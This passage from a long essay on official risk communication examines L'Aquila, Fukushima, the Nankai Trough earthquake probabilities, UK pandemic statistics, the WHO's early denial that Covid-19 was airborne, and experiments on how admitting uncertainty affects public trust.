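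Changes in method make it hard to follow a risk from one edition to the next. According to the Lords committee, one extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood in the 2019 assessment. It now means roughly a fivefold increase. The period used to assess natural hazards went from five years to two and back to five. Influenza, storms and heavy snow all moved on the 2019 grid because the method had changed.

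The "Looking Back" section of the Cabinet Office's July 2026 report lists the emergencies of the previous year, including a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue, three severe storms, an outbreak of meningitis in Kent and a temperature of 37.3°C in Suffolk. The section does not give the score that each kind of event had in earlier registers, or state whether any event was as bad as the registers' scenario for it. The Covid-19 Inquiry made this kind of comparison for infectious diseases, but only after the pandemic had shown that the scenarios were inadequate.

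## 2009 to 2025: earthquake and nuclear accident information in Italy and Japan

Officials have months to write a national risk register, but in March 2009 officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila had about a day to decide what to tell residents who had been feeling small earthquakes for months. A deputy department head reassured the residents, and Italian courts later convicted him of manslaughter. During a nuclear accident in 2011, Japanese officials and a power company withheld some of what they knew from the public. In 2025 a Japanese government committee published two different estimates for the same future earthquake.

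### The reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila became frequent in January 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and his warnings alarmed people in the area. On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called experts from the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government, to meet there the next day. In a telephone call that police were recording for another investigation, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

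The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. According to the minutes, which the participants signed only after the earthquake, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a large earthquake unlikely but said that nobody could rule one out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, recorded a television interview before the meeting that aired afterwards. He said that scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily discharging energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested a glass of wine.

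De Bernardinis was wrong about the energy, because a few hundred small tremors hardly reduce the strain on a fault. Each increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much as one of 4.1. If anything, the tremors were a reason for more caution. An international commission that the Italian government later appointed found that a swarm of tremors can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more and still leave it below 1%. An accurate statement would have been that a destructive earthquake was unlikely in the next few days but more likely than usual, and that many of the city's buildings might not withstand one.

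Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left their homes after a strong tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Two more tremors came on the night of 5 April, one before midnight and one after, but some of these families stayed indoors. At 3.32 a.m. on 6 April, six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

### What the Italian courts punished

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi found De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. He convicted them for analysing the risk superficially and giving the public vague and misleading information, not for failing to predict the earthquake, which the prosecutors accepted was impossible. He linked their conduct to 29 of the deaths, mainly because relatives testified that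 the victims used to go outside after tremors and had stopped because of the reassurance.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. The judges found that the experts' assessment was not negligent by the scientific standards of the time, and that informing the public was the civil protection department's job. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

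In the end, the courts punished one official for a reassurance that had no scientific basis and that they believed had led particular people to stay indoors. They punished no one for giving a low probability or for calling the meeting to calm people. The link between the interview and the deaths rested on relatives' memories of why the victims had stayed inside, and those memories may have changed after the disaster.

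Thousands of scientists had signed petitions saying that Italy was putting science on trial. Shore (2012), a physicist at the University of Pisa, replied in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* that the case concerned false reassurance. He argued that telling people they had nothing to worry about was "completely meaningless and impossible", because nobody can rule out an event that nobody can predict. He also blamed the experts for staying silent when they knew what the meeting had discussed and could have corrected the official at once.

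Shore was right about the reassurance, and the final rulings support him. But the petitioners had reason to worry about the first verdict, because Billi had also judged the quality of the experts' analysis and sentenced them to prison for it. The appeal removed that threat, but if only the department has a duty to inform the public, an expert who hears an official misstate the science apparently has no legal duty to correct it. Donovan, Borie and Blackburn, in *Changing the Paradigm for Risk Communication*, attribute part of the failure to intermediaries who change the meaning of advice when they reword it. A simple remedy would be for experts to publish their own summary on the day they meet.

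The evidence about how the trial affected advisers is mostly anecdotal. The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, and several colleagues offered to resign the day after the 2012 verdict, saying they could not work calmly under such conditions. Three months later, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials passed on a warning of possible further shocks. Thousands of people spent a January night out of their homes, but no damaging earthquake followed. Some commentators attributed the warning to fear of prosecution, but officials who remembered L'Aquila might have issued it even without the trial.

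Scientists can speak frankly about the same kind of danger, as one did during a later swarm in Japan. Small earthquakes became more frequent near the city of Suzu, on the Noto peninsula, from the end of 2020. Yoshihiro Hiramatsu of Kanazawa University describes his warnings in the Seismological Society of Japan's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information and the Future of Disaster Measures* (2026). From the autumn of 2021 he repeatedly said in the local media that an earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7 was possible, and that people across the northern peninsula should prepare for violent shaking and perhaps a tsunami. He also briefed Suzu's mayor in person, to check that officials had understood him. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck on 1 January 2024. It directly killed more than 200 people, many of them in old wooden houses, so it is hard to tell how much his warnings helped.

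### Fukushima: the forecasts that did not reach evacuees

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material. Its forecasts required data on how much the plant was releasing, but the instruments that should have measured this had lost power. Officials therefore ran SPEEDI with an assumed release of one unit an hour. The resulting maps could show the direction of the plume but not how dangerous it was.

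The Japanese government did not publish a map of estimated radiation from the Fukushima Daiichi plant until 23 March 2011, and it released most of its forecasts of where the radiation would spread only from late April. The science ministry had given some of these forecasts to the US military on 14 March. Thousands of people from the coastal town of Namie had already moved inland to Tsushima, a district north-west of the plant. On 15 March the wind carried a large release of radioactive material in that direction, and rain and snow brought it to the ground. The residents learned only later that they had fled to one of the most contaminated areas.

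Investigators disagreed about how much the forecasts would have helped. A government-appointed committee thought that knowing even the plume's direction would have let towns choose better evacuation routes and times. The parliamentary inquiry judged the forecasts too inaccurate to base the first evacuations on. Both views are plausible. The maps changed every hour, and using them would have required knowing when the next large release was coming. But uncertainty was a weak reason to withhold the forecasts from people who were already choosing where to go. United Nations scientists later concluded that the public's radiation doses were too low to cause a detectable rise in cancer, so the clearest harm was the loss of public trust.

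### How TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown"

On 12 March a spokesman for Japan's nuclear regulator told reporters that fuel might be melting. The regulator soon replaced him at its briefings. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), spoke of "core damage" rather than melting.

According to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*, TEPCO's internal manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's fuel. On 14 March the company told the authorities that a computer simulation put the damage at 25–55%, but did not call this a meltdown. It first used the word in May, after another simulation showed that nearly all the fuel in one reactor had melted.

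In February 2016, TEPCO disclosed that the manual would have allowed it to declare a meltdown within three days, and it asked three lawyers to investigate, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In June the lawyers found that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president in 2011, had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". A public relations employee had passed the instruction to a vice-president during a news conference. TEPCO (2016) accepted the finding and apologised. Its new president, Naomi Hirose, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup," according to the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016).

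It is less clear who wanted the word avoided. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had put pressure on Shimizu. But they had no direct evidence, and Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, denied it, according to AP. A later inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata prefecture concluded that the instruction was Shimizu's own.

The lawyers found that the delay had broken no law. TEPCO had given the regulator the percentages of core damage, so officials could understand how serious the accident was without the word "meltdown", but the public needed it. A definition in a manual is useful to the public only if outsiders know about it and can ask whether the figures meet it. Niigata prefecture could ask because TEPCO wanted its agreement to restart another large plant there. The prefecture's long investigation of the accident led to the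 discovery of the manual.

### The parliamentary inquiry and the new regulator

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission, with the power to demand documents. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a local resident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers. They published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in July 2012.

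The commission called the accident "man-made" and said it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", as Banks reports in *The Fukushima accident*. It blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Its survey found that only about a fifth of the people in the towns beside the plant knew of the accident when the first evacuation order came, on the evening of 11 March. In a foreword to the English edition, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience to authority. Critics replied that blaming a national culture excuses the people who made the decisions.

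The evidence that the tsunami was foreseeable came partly from an official estimate. In 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee estimated a chance of about 20% that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur within 30 years somewhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. The Cabinet Office persuaded the committee to add a warning that the data were limited. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the estimate to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, well above the ground the reactors stood on. The company asked for more research and did not build new defences. The 2011 tsunami was about that high, although it came from a much larger earthquake than the committee had described.

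In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence, partly because it doubted that the estimate was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. The Supreme Court finalized the acquittal of the two surviving executives in March 2025. The caveat was honest, but it made it easier for the company to disregard the figure.

Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Britain's agriculture ministry and the US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. In September 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members with the Diet's consent, and the authority publishes its papers and broadcasts its meetings. Most of its first staff came from the old regulator, but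 the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The authority later stopped relying on SPEEDI for evacuations. Under its guidelines, people within about five kilometres leave as soon as a plant reports a severe emergency. People up to about 30 kilometres away first shelter indoors, and leave if radiation measurements reach set levels. Measurements are more reliable than forecasts when details of the release are unknown, but they show contamination only after it has arrived. Several prefectures objected for this reason, and in 2016 the government allowed them to use forecasts on their own responsibility.

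### How Japan estimates the next Nankai Trough earthquake

The Earthquake Research Committee also estimates the chance of a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast. One tectonic plate slides beneath another there, and the boundary sticks until accumulated strain makes it slip. Earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or more have occurred there roughly every 90 to 150 years since 1361, most recently in 1944 and 1946.

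For years the committee relied on the time-predictable model, which assumes that strain builds up at a constant rate and causes an earthquake when it reaches a fixed limit. A larger slip releases more strain, so the strain takes longer to reach the limit again. The model therefore uses the size of the last earthquake to predict when the next one will happen, but not how large it will be.

The committee measured each earthquake's size by how far it had lifted Murotsu, a harbour on the island of Shikoku. The traditional figures were 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.2 metres in 1854 and 1.15 metres in 1946. The second earthquake came 147 years after the first, and the third about 91 years after the second, which implies a recovery of 12 to 13 millimetres a year. At 13 millimetres a year, recovery from the 1946 uplift would take about 88 years, which would put the next earthquake around 2034.

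Real earthquakes are less regular, so the committee turns the average wait into a probability. Let F(t) be the chance that the interval between two earthquakes is no longer than t years. If t years have already passed without one, the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years is:

[F(t+30) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The numerator is the chance that the interval ends within those 30 years. Dividing by the denominator excludes shorter intervals, which the years without an earthquake have already ruled out.

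The Earthquake Research Committee's revised estimate, *Long-term Evaluation of Seismic Activity along the Nankai Trough* (2025), uses the harbour data to put the average interval between great earthquakes at 95.9 years, with a typical variation of 17%. On 1 January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last one. If F(t) is the probability that an interval lasts at most t years, the committee's distribution, which describes steady loading with random disturbances, gives F(79) = 0.144 and F(109) = 0.800. The probability of an earthquake within 30 years of that date is therefore (0.800 − 0.144) ÷ (1 − 0.144), or 77%.

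The committee's other method uses only the dates of the six earthquakes since 1361, without the harbour data. This gives a longer average interval, 117.4 years, with a variation of 20%. F(79) is then 0.028 and F(109) is 0.392, so the probability is (0.392 − 0.028) ÷ (1 − 0.028), or 37%. Including the harbour data doubles this result, although the formula and the number of quiet years are the same.

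### Doubts about the harbour and the committee's debate

The estimate of the uplift in 1707 comes from old documents, chiefly those of a family of harbour officials who recorded the depth of the water. The records do not show which of two kinds of measuring rod the officials used. One of the depths dates from about 50 years after the earthquake, and work on the harbour may have changed the depth in the meantime. In 2024 the geophysicist Manabu Hashimoto and two colleagues concluded that the uplift could have been from 1.4 to 2.4 metres.

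This uncertainty matters a great deal because the model uses so little data. If the harbour rose 1.4 metres in 1707, the 147 years before the next earthquake equal 105 years per metre of uplift, and at that rate the uplift of 1946 implies another earthquake around 2067. If it rose 2.4 metres, the same calculation gives 2016. Each date relies on a single interval, and the interval from 1854 to 1946 cannot show which date is more accurate, because the uplift of 1854 is also uncertain by about half a metre.

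The model itself is also disputed. The harbour data imply that the land there sinks by about 11 millimetres a year between earthquakes, while modern surveys show 5 to 7. Studies of small repeating earthquakes have not found the pattern the model predicts. The model's defenders point to simulations in which the Nankai Trough roughly follows this pattern, and one study found that the pattern holds back to 684 if the unusual earthquake of 1605 is left out. Three earthquakes at one harbour are too few to settle the dispute.

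Keiichi Ozawa, a newspaper reporter and one of Hashimoto's co-authors, had obtained records of the discussions that preceded the committee's 2013 estimate. He reported that seismologists had wanted to give the lower figure more prominence, and that disaster-prevention specialists had objected that this would weaken preparations and make funding harder to obtain. The 2013 report gave 60–70% in its main text and put the other method's 10–30% in the explanatory notes. According to a summary of the revision by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025), the committee's parent body, the committee then updated only the higher figure each year, although it had not judged either method scientifically better.

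The higher figure reached "about 80%" in January 2025. The announcement came two days after an earthquake near the western end of the trough, and some people wondered whether the earthquake had raised the danger. The Japan Meteorological Agency's note on the long-term probabilities (2025) explained that the calculated value had risen by only about one percentage point. Rounding had changed the wording from "70–80%" to "about 80%".

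### Two ranges in place of one figure

On 26 September 2025 the committee replaced the 80% with two ranges. A new version of the time-predictable model, which allows for errors in the uplift data, gave 60–90% or more. The method that uses only the dates of past earthquakes gave 20–50%. The committee had never before listed two probabilities for one earthquake, according to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). The Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) told the public that the figures changed because of the new method of calculation, not because of a sudden change in the danger.

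JST reported that disaster officials in the areas at risk found the two ranges confusing. These officials have to explain the figures to residents, who may reasonably ask which range to believe. The committee answered that scientists could not yet tell which method was better. It advised officials to tell people that the danger is in the highest of its three ranks, which covers probabilities of 26% or more. If officials needed a number, the committee advised them to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. JST warned against merging the ranges into "20–90%", because they come from different assumptions.

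Each range also covers only 70% of the plausible results under its method, so even if the method is sound, there is a 30% chance that the right figure lies outside the range. Nobody knows how likely each method is to be wrong. Critics found the same gap in the safety reports on particle colliders.

The advice about ranks is simpler, but the bottom of the lower range, 20%, falls below the 26% threshold. The average result, about 40%, is well above it, but depends on including the earthquake of 1605, which caused a large tsunami but little shaking and may have happened elsewhere. Without that earthquake, the same method gives 4–30%, with an average of about 20%, which would put the danger in the middle rank. The committee says this estimate might become the better one if research shows that the 1605 earthquake did not belong to the series.

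Stressing the higher range is a judgement about preparation, not about which estimate is more accurate. The specialists Ozawa described had made a similar judgement in 2013, but readers could not tell this from the main text. In 2025 the committee published both results and explained why it preferred one for public messages. Outsiders can also read some of its drafts, one of which called the new calculation "more reliable". The introduction to the final report omits that description.

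The choice hardly matters for many local decisions. For example, a town that would build an evacuation tower for a 20% chance would also build one for an 80% chance. It matters more when regions compete for money, and a high figure for one place can make others look safe. Hiramatsu recalls that official estimates drew attention to a fault under the city of Kanazawa, while the northern Noto peninsula seemed low-risk because nobody had assessed its faults. He was still considering how to correct this impression when a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Noto in 2007.

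Readers can also mistakenly combine the probability with the official worst case of 298,000 deaths. The probability ranges cover any earthquake of about magnitude 8 or 9, while the worst case assumes the largest possible one. Researchers have found no evidence of an earthquake that large in several thousand years of records, and the committee thinks it is at least ten times rarer than ordinary great earthquakes. Readers can make a similar mistake with the pandemic entry in Britain's risk register.

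Japan also issues short-term alerts, which resemble the statement L'Aquila never received. On 8 August 2024, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 at the western end of the Nankai Trough, the Meteorological Agency announced for the first time that a great earthquake was more likely than usual. It put the chance at about one in several hundred over the next week. The government asked people to check their preparations but carry on with daily life. No great earthquake followed. The Seismological Society's 2026 volume contains sharply different verdicts on the alerts. Nobuo Fukuwa, an earthquake engineer who helped design the system, concedes the first alert caused some confusion, but says people reacted more calmly in 2025 to an announcement in January and a similar alert for northern Japan in December. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi wants to abolish the Nankai alerts and strengthen preparations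 across the whole country instead.

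## 2020 to 2023: pandemic figures, statistics watchdogs and experiments on uncertainty

During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers and their advisers presented figures on live television, often daily, and used them to justify closing schools and businesses. Most of the checks on official risk information are too slow to keep up with daily figures. An American agency may take 120 days to answer a request for correction. Britain had a regulator that could object within days, and in 2020 it did so over the government's testing figures and a chart of possible deaths.

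### The Office for Statistics Regulation and its Code

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, a public body that answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. The Act requires the Authority to publish a code of practice for official statistics. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, maintains the code and judges whether departments follow it. The head of the office works independently of the government's statisticians.

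The current edition of the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) has ten principles under three headings: trustworthiness (the people who produce the figures), quality (data and methods) and value (usefulness to the public). One principle is that producers should not hold back statistics "because they make for uncomfortable reading".

The Code also sets standards for how public bodies use figures in speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts. Public bodies should publish the figures before or when they use them, follow the advice of their own analysts, and avoid quoting figures out of context or "placing undue certainty on them". These standards apply to ministers and their political advisers as well as statisticians. The American Information Quality Act has no equivalent, because its guidelines exclude press releases.

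The regulator can accredit official statistics that meet the Code, and can later withdraw the accreditation. In January 2014 the Authority withdrew this status from police crime figures for England and Wales after a police officer told MPs that forces were keeping crimes out of their records. Inspectors confirmed the problem that November, estimating that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them.

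The regulator can withdraw accreditation only from statistics that have it, and most official statements about catastrophes are not official statistics. Probabilities in the national risk register are officials' judgements, for example, and projections of an epidemic come from models. The regulator does not regulate the content of models, though it may investigate how public bodies use them publicly. For statements that are not official statistics, it relies on asking departments to publish the data, writing public letters and informing Parliament. It cannot fine anyone, order a correction or stop a minister from repeating a figure.

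### The testing figures

In April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that Britain would carry out 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced a total of 122,347, which included 27,497 kits posted to people's homes and 12,872 sent to other sites, whether or not anyone had used them. Without these 40,369 kits the total was 81,978, below the target. Officials gave the breakdown at the time, so journalists could calculate the lower figure.

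Sir David Norgrove, the Authority's chair, wrote to Hancock on 11 May and again, more sharply, on 2 June. He said the aim seemed to be "to show the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding". According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *COVID-19 testing data*, he wanted the figures to show how common the disease was and to help manage the testing programme.

Hancock replied that the department had built the programme at great speed and was still developing its data systems. He promised a weekly publication on how many people the testing and tracing service reached and how quickly. Publication began that month. Five weeks later, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *NHS Test and Trace statistics (England)*, praised the statisticians for independently choosing what to publish and for explaining revisions clearly. But the publication still could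 not show how much the programme reduced the virus's spread, or how many of the people asked to isolate did so. In August the government cut its running total of "tests made available" by about 1.3 million.

The public therefore got better figures within weeks of the complaint. The review relied mainly on published information and did not examine the statistical methods in detail, so it was better evidence of openness than of accuracy. The case was also easy for a regulator to judge, because a test kit in the post was obviously not a completed test.

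### The scenario of 4,000 deaths a day

At a press conference on 31 October 2020, the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented slides, and then the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown in England. One chart showed curves from four modelling groups for daily deaths that winter if policy and behaviour did not change. The highest passed 4,000 a day. The UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) describe the curves as early working analysis from the week of 9 October, and as scenarios, not predictions. The government did not publish the workings with the slides.

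Outsiders could still test the start of each curve. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, did not have the data, so they used software to read values off the chart. The model with the highest peak implied about 1,000 deaths on 1 November, when the actual average was just over 200. The other three implied about 486, 266 and 234. Most people who died around 1 November had caught the virus by early or mid-October, so later restrictions cannot explain a fivefold gap. Actual deaths had also diverged from the curve before the public saw it, so calling it a scenario does not excuse the error. Two of the other curves were close to the actual figure, but viewers could not tell which to trust.

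The government had better evidence for alarm. Ten days earlier, SPI-M-O, the official group of epidemic modellers, had warned in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) that infections, hospital admissions and deaths in England were already exceeding the worst-case scenario used for planning. Johnson referred to that scenario at the press conference, but the government had not published the data and assumptions behind it, as the Office for Statistics Regulation pointed out in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*. The sources for the slides appeared three days after the slides.

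The regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance on 5 November (Humpherson, 2020, *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*). He asked governments to publish the sources of any data they present, the data behind major decisions, and the results, methods and main assumptions of any model they refer to. He also sent the letter to the House of Commons committee that oversees public administration. Vallance agreed the next day that timely publication mattered, but said his office did not own the data, which could cause delays (Vallance, 2020, *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*).

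In the House of Lords on 9 November, Lord Lilley, a Conservative, complained that the government's errors all exaggerated the danger and so favoured a lockdown. The health minister Lord Bethell accepted the regulator's criticism but denied that the modelling was political, and said the modellers' six-week projections in October had been remarkably accurate (Hansard (2020)). Asked why the chart with 4,000 deaths had been modified, he said it had contained a presentational error. He seems to have confused two charts. The correction printed on the slides concerns the six-week projections of admissions and deaths. Newspapers reported that it lowered the top of the range for daily deaths from about 1,500 to 1,000. The slides carry no correction to the four winter curves on the chart with 4,000 deaths.

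The regulator obtained promises of openness but never ruled on whether 4,000 deaths a day was plausible, which was outside its powers. Its letter came on 5 November, the day after MPs approved the lockdown. The regulator had already published a statement in May asking ministers not to rely on unpublished figures, and in August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) complained of two major announcements in a single week without the supporting data. Public criticism got particular figures released, but it did not stop ministers from relying on unpublished figures in 2020. Five years later the regulator wrote its requests into the *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (Office for Statistics Regulation).

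### The WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. It advised people to stay a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces.

Specialists in hospital infection used "airborne" only for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances in particles smaller than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They called anything larger a droplet and expected it to fall quickly. But in still air a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Falling speed increases with the square of the diameter, so a 10-micron particle, which the specialists would call a droplet, takes about eight minutes. That is long enough for someone across the room to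 breathe it in.

The WHO's scientific brief that weekend said that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, because investigators would normally attribute an infection from a close contact to droplets, even though people standing close together also share air. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the analysis would not report airborne transmission if the virus was airborne, and a 100% chance if it was not. Someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely should then lower the probability of airborne spread only from 50% to 44%.

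There was also some evidence of airborne spread. In a laboratory experiment published in March, the virus stayed infectious in a fine mist for three hours, although the WHO objected that a machine had made the mist and a cough might behave differently. In Washington state, 53 of the 61 choir members who attended a rehearsal on 10 March became confirmed or probable cases. Newspapers reported the outbreak the day after the WHO's post. This evidence did not prove that airborne spread was common, but it made a flat denial unjustified.

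Thirty-six scientists led by Lidia Morawska, an Australian physicist who studies airborne particles, raised the matter with the WHO at the beginning of April. In July she and Donald Milton published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described infection by inhaled particles more plainly in its public advice from April 2021, and used the word "airborne" from that December. In 2024, after a long consultation, it proposed the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size, dropping the 5-micron boundary, and the phrase "through the air" for how the diseases they carry spread.

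The flat denial did harm because it made cheap precautions look pointless. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence in March 2020 gave a 30% chance that airborne spread mattered, and that keeping a school's windows open would cost £1,000 in heating and prevent £10,000 of harm if airborne spread did matter. The expected benefit is £3,000, which exceeds the cost, so the school should keep the windows open. A head teacher who believes the denial puts the chance at zero and will keep them closed however large the possible benefit.

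The denial was also hard to revise. If the WHO had said that the virus seemed to spread mainly by droplets but that airborne spread was possible, it could have strengthened the second claim as evidence arrived. Instead it had to contradict a statement it had labelled a fact. It made some of its later changes quietly, on web pages that people who had seen the original post had no particular reason to revisit. When Soumya Swaminathan left as the WHO's chief scientist in 2022, she said she regretted that it had not clearly called the virus airborne much earlier.

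The WHO had reason to be cautious, because hospitals normally have to use tight-fitting respirators for diseases labelled "airborne", and these were scarce. Nobody knows how many infections a better statement would have prevented, because governments also had their own advisers. Britain, for instance, was emphasising handwashing before the WHO's post. On 4 March Hancock called it the most important thing a person could do. In July government scientists endorsed an estimate that good hand hygiene might reduce acute respiratory infections by 16%, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). The government added "Fresh Air" to its slogan "Hands, Face, Space" only in March 2021.

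### The Covid-19 Inquiry on public communication

The inquiry's first report covered the risk assessments made before the pandemic. The second, published in November 2025, examined what the British governments told the public after the pandemic began. It judged that the "Stay Home" campaign of March 2020 had achieved its aim. Polling suggested that 94% of people had seen and understood the message.

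Some people followed the message too closely. The rules allowed people to leave home for medical care or to escape abuse, but the campaign hardly mentioned these exceptions, much as British ministers had once left out the conditions on which the safety of beef depended. The head of the health service in England, Sir Simon Stevens, feared that people with cancer or heart disease would put off getting help. Almost three weeks after the lockdown was announced, the government launched a campaign telling victims of abuse that they could leave home. The Treasury found that by May 56% of construction workers were not working, although the rules allowed building to continue. Other causes may have kept some of them at home, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government should have dealt with the problem earlier.

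The inquiry also criticised ministers for repeatedly saying that they were "following the science". It found that this gave the misleading impression that they relied only on SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group (passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). Ministers were also weighing economic and social advice, which the public could not see. The phrase may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some scientists received.

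Few behavioural experts helped write the messages. An earlier advisory group had covered behaviour and communication, but when the government set up its successor in February 2020, it left out communication because it considered that an operational matter. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, thought the government had confused the wording of a message, which is its job, with the science of how people respond to it.

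The inquiry's evidence on trust was mostly about officials' conduct. In England, public confidence in the UK government's handling of the pandemic fell clearly in the days after newspapers reported that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had travelled during the lockdown. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall in the same way, which suggests that the reports caused the drop. In December 2021, after news of parties in Downing Street, 46% of people told a pollster that they were unlikely to follow restrictions over Christmas. Of those, 21% (about one adult in ten overall) gave the government's own rule-breaking as the reason, although stated reasons are not always the real ones.

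Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, except for reasons such as national security, personal safety or commercial confidentiality. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) accepts the principle but adds a wider exception, under which ministers could withhold advice if sharing it might "drive unintended or harmful outcomes", taking into account factors including "public opinion". A minister afraid of causing panic could use this exception to withhold the advice most likely to cause alarm, which is often what people most need.

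### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect that admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this expectation in five experiments with 5,780 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). People read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

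People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, about 42% of the people who saw the uncertainty would still trust the figure more than the average person who did not see it. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website and the results were much the same, so the effect is less likely to have depended on the artificial setting, although only readers willing to answer questions took part.

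During the pandemic, researchers repeated the test with figures that worried people. John Kerr and colleagues (2023) gave COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people in several countries. Including a numerical range reduced trust in the number slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in the source. In their further studies, a vague statement that the figure was uncertain could reduce both, though the effect varied between countries and subjects. Officials who add "this is uncertain" without saying by how much may therefore lose trust, as they feared, while telling readers little.

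Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on vaccine messages with nationally representative samples totalling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some messages openly described a COVID-19 vaccine's good or bad features, while others were vague and reassuring. Open information about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

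The message people trust more can also be the less persuasive one. In a British experiment by Kerr and colleagues, people rated a balanced message about nuclear power as more trustworthy than a persuasive one, but those who read the persuasive message were more likely to vote for new plants. An official who wants a particular decision may therefore prefer the less trusted message. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) advises communicators to decide first whether they mean to inform or to persuade. It suggests that persuasion may be defensible in an acute emergency, when people have only seconds to act. It also notes that hardly anyone tested the messages governments used during the pandemic. Several of these researchers worked at the same Cambridge centre, which promoted open communication, so Petersen's independent results are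 a useful check on their findings.

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after a single message, but in a crisis people hear many messages and see some of them turn out wrong. Two studies came closer to these conditions. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and found that playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could increase support at first, but that a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also sometimes reduced trust. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave 328 adults either a confident or a cautious announcement about a vaccine, then told them that it worked less well than expected. Willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version.

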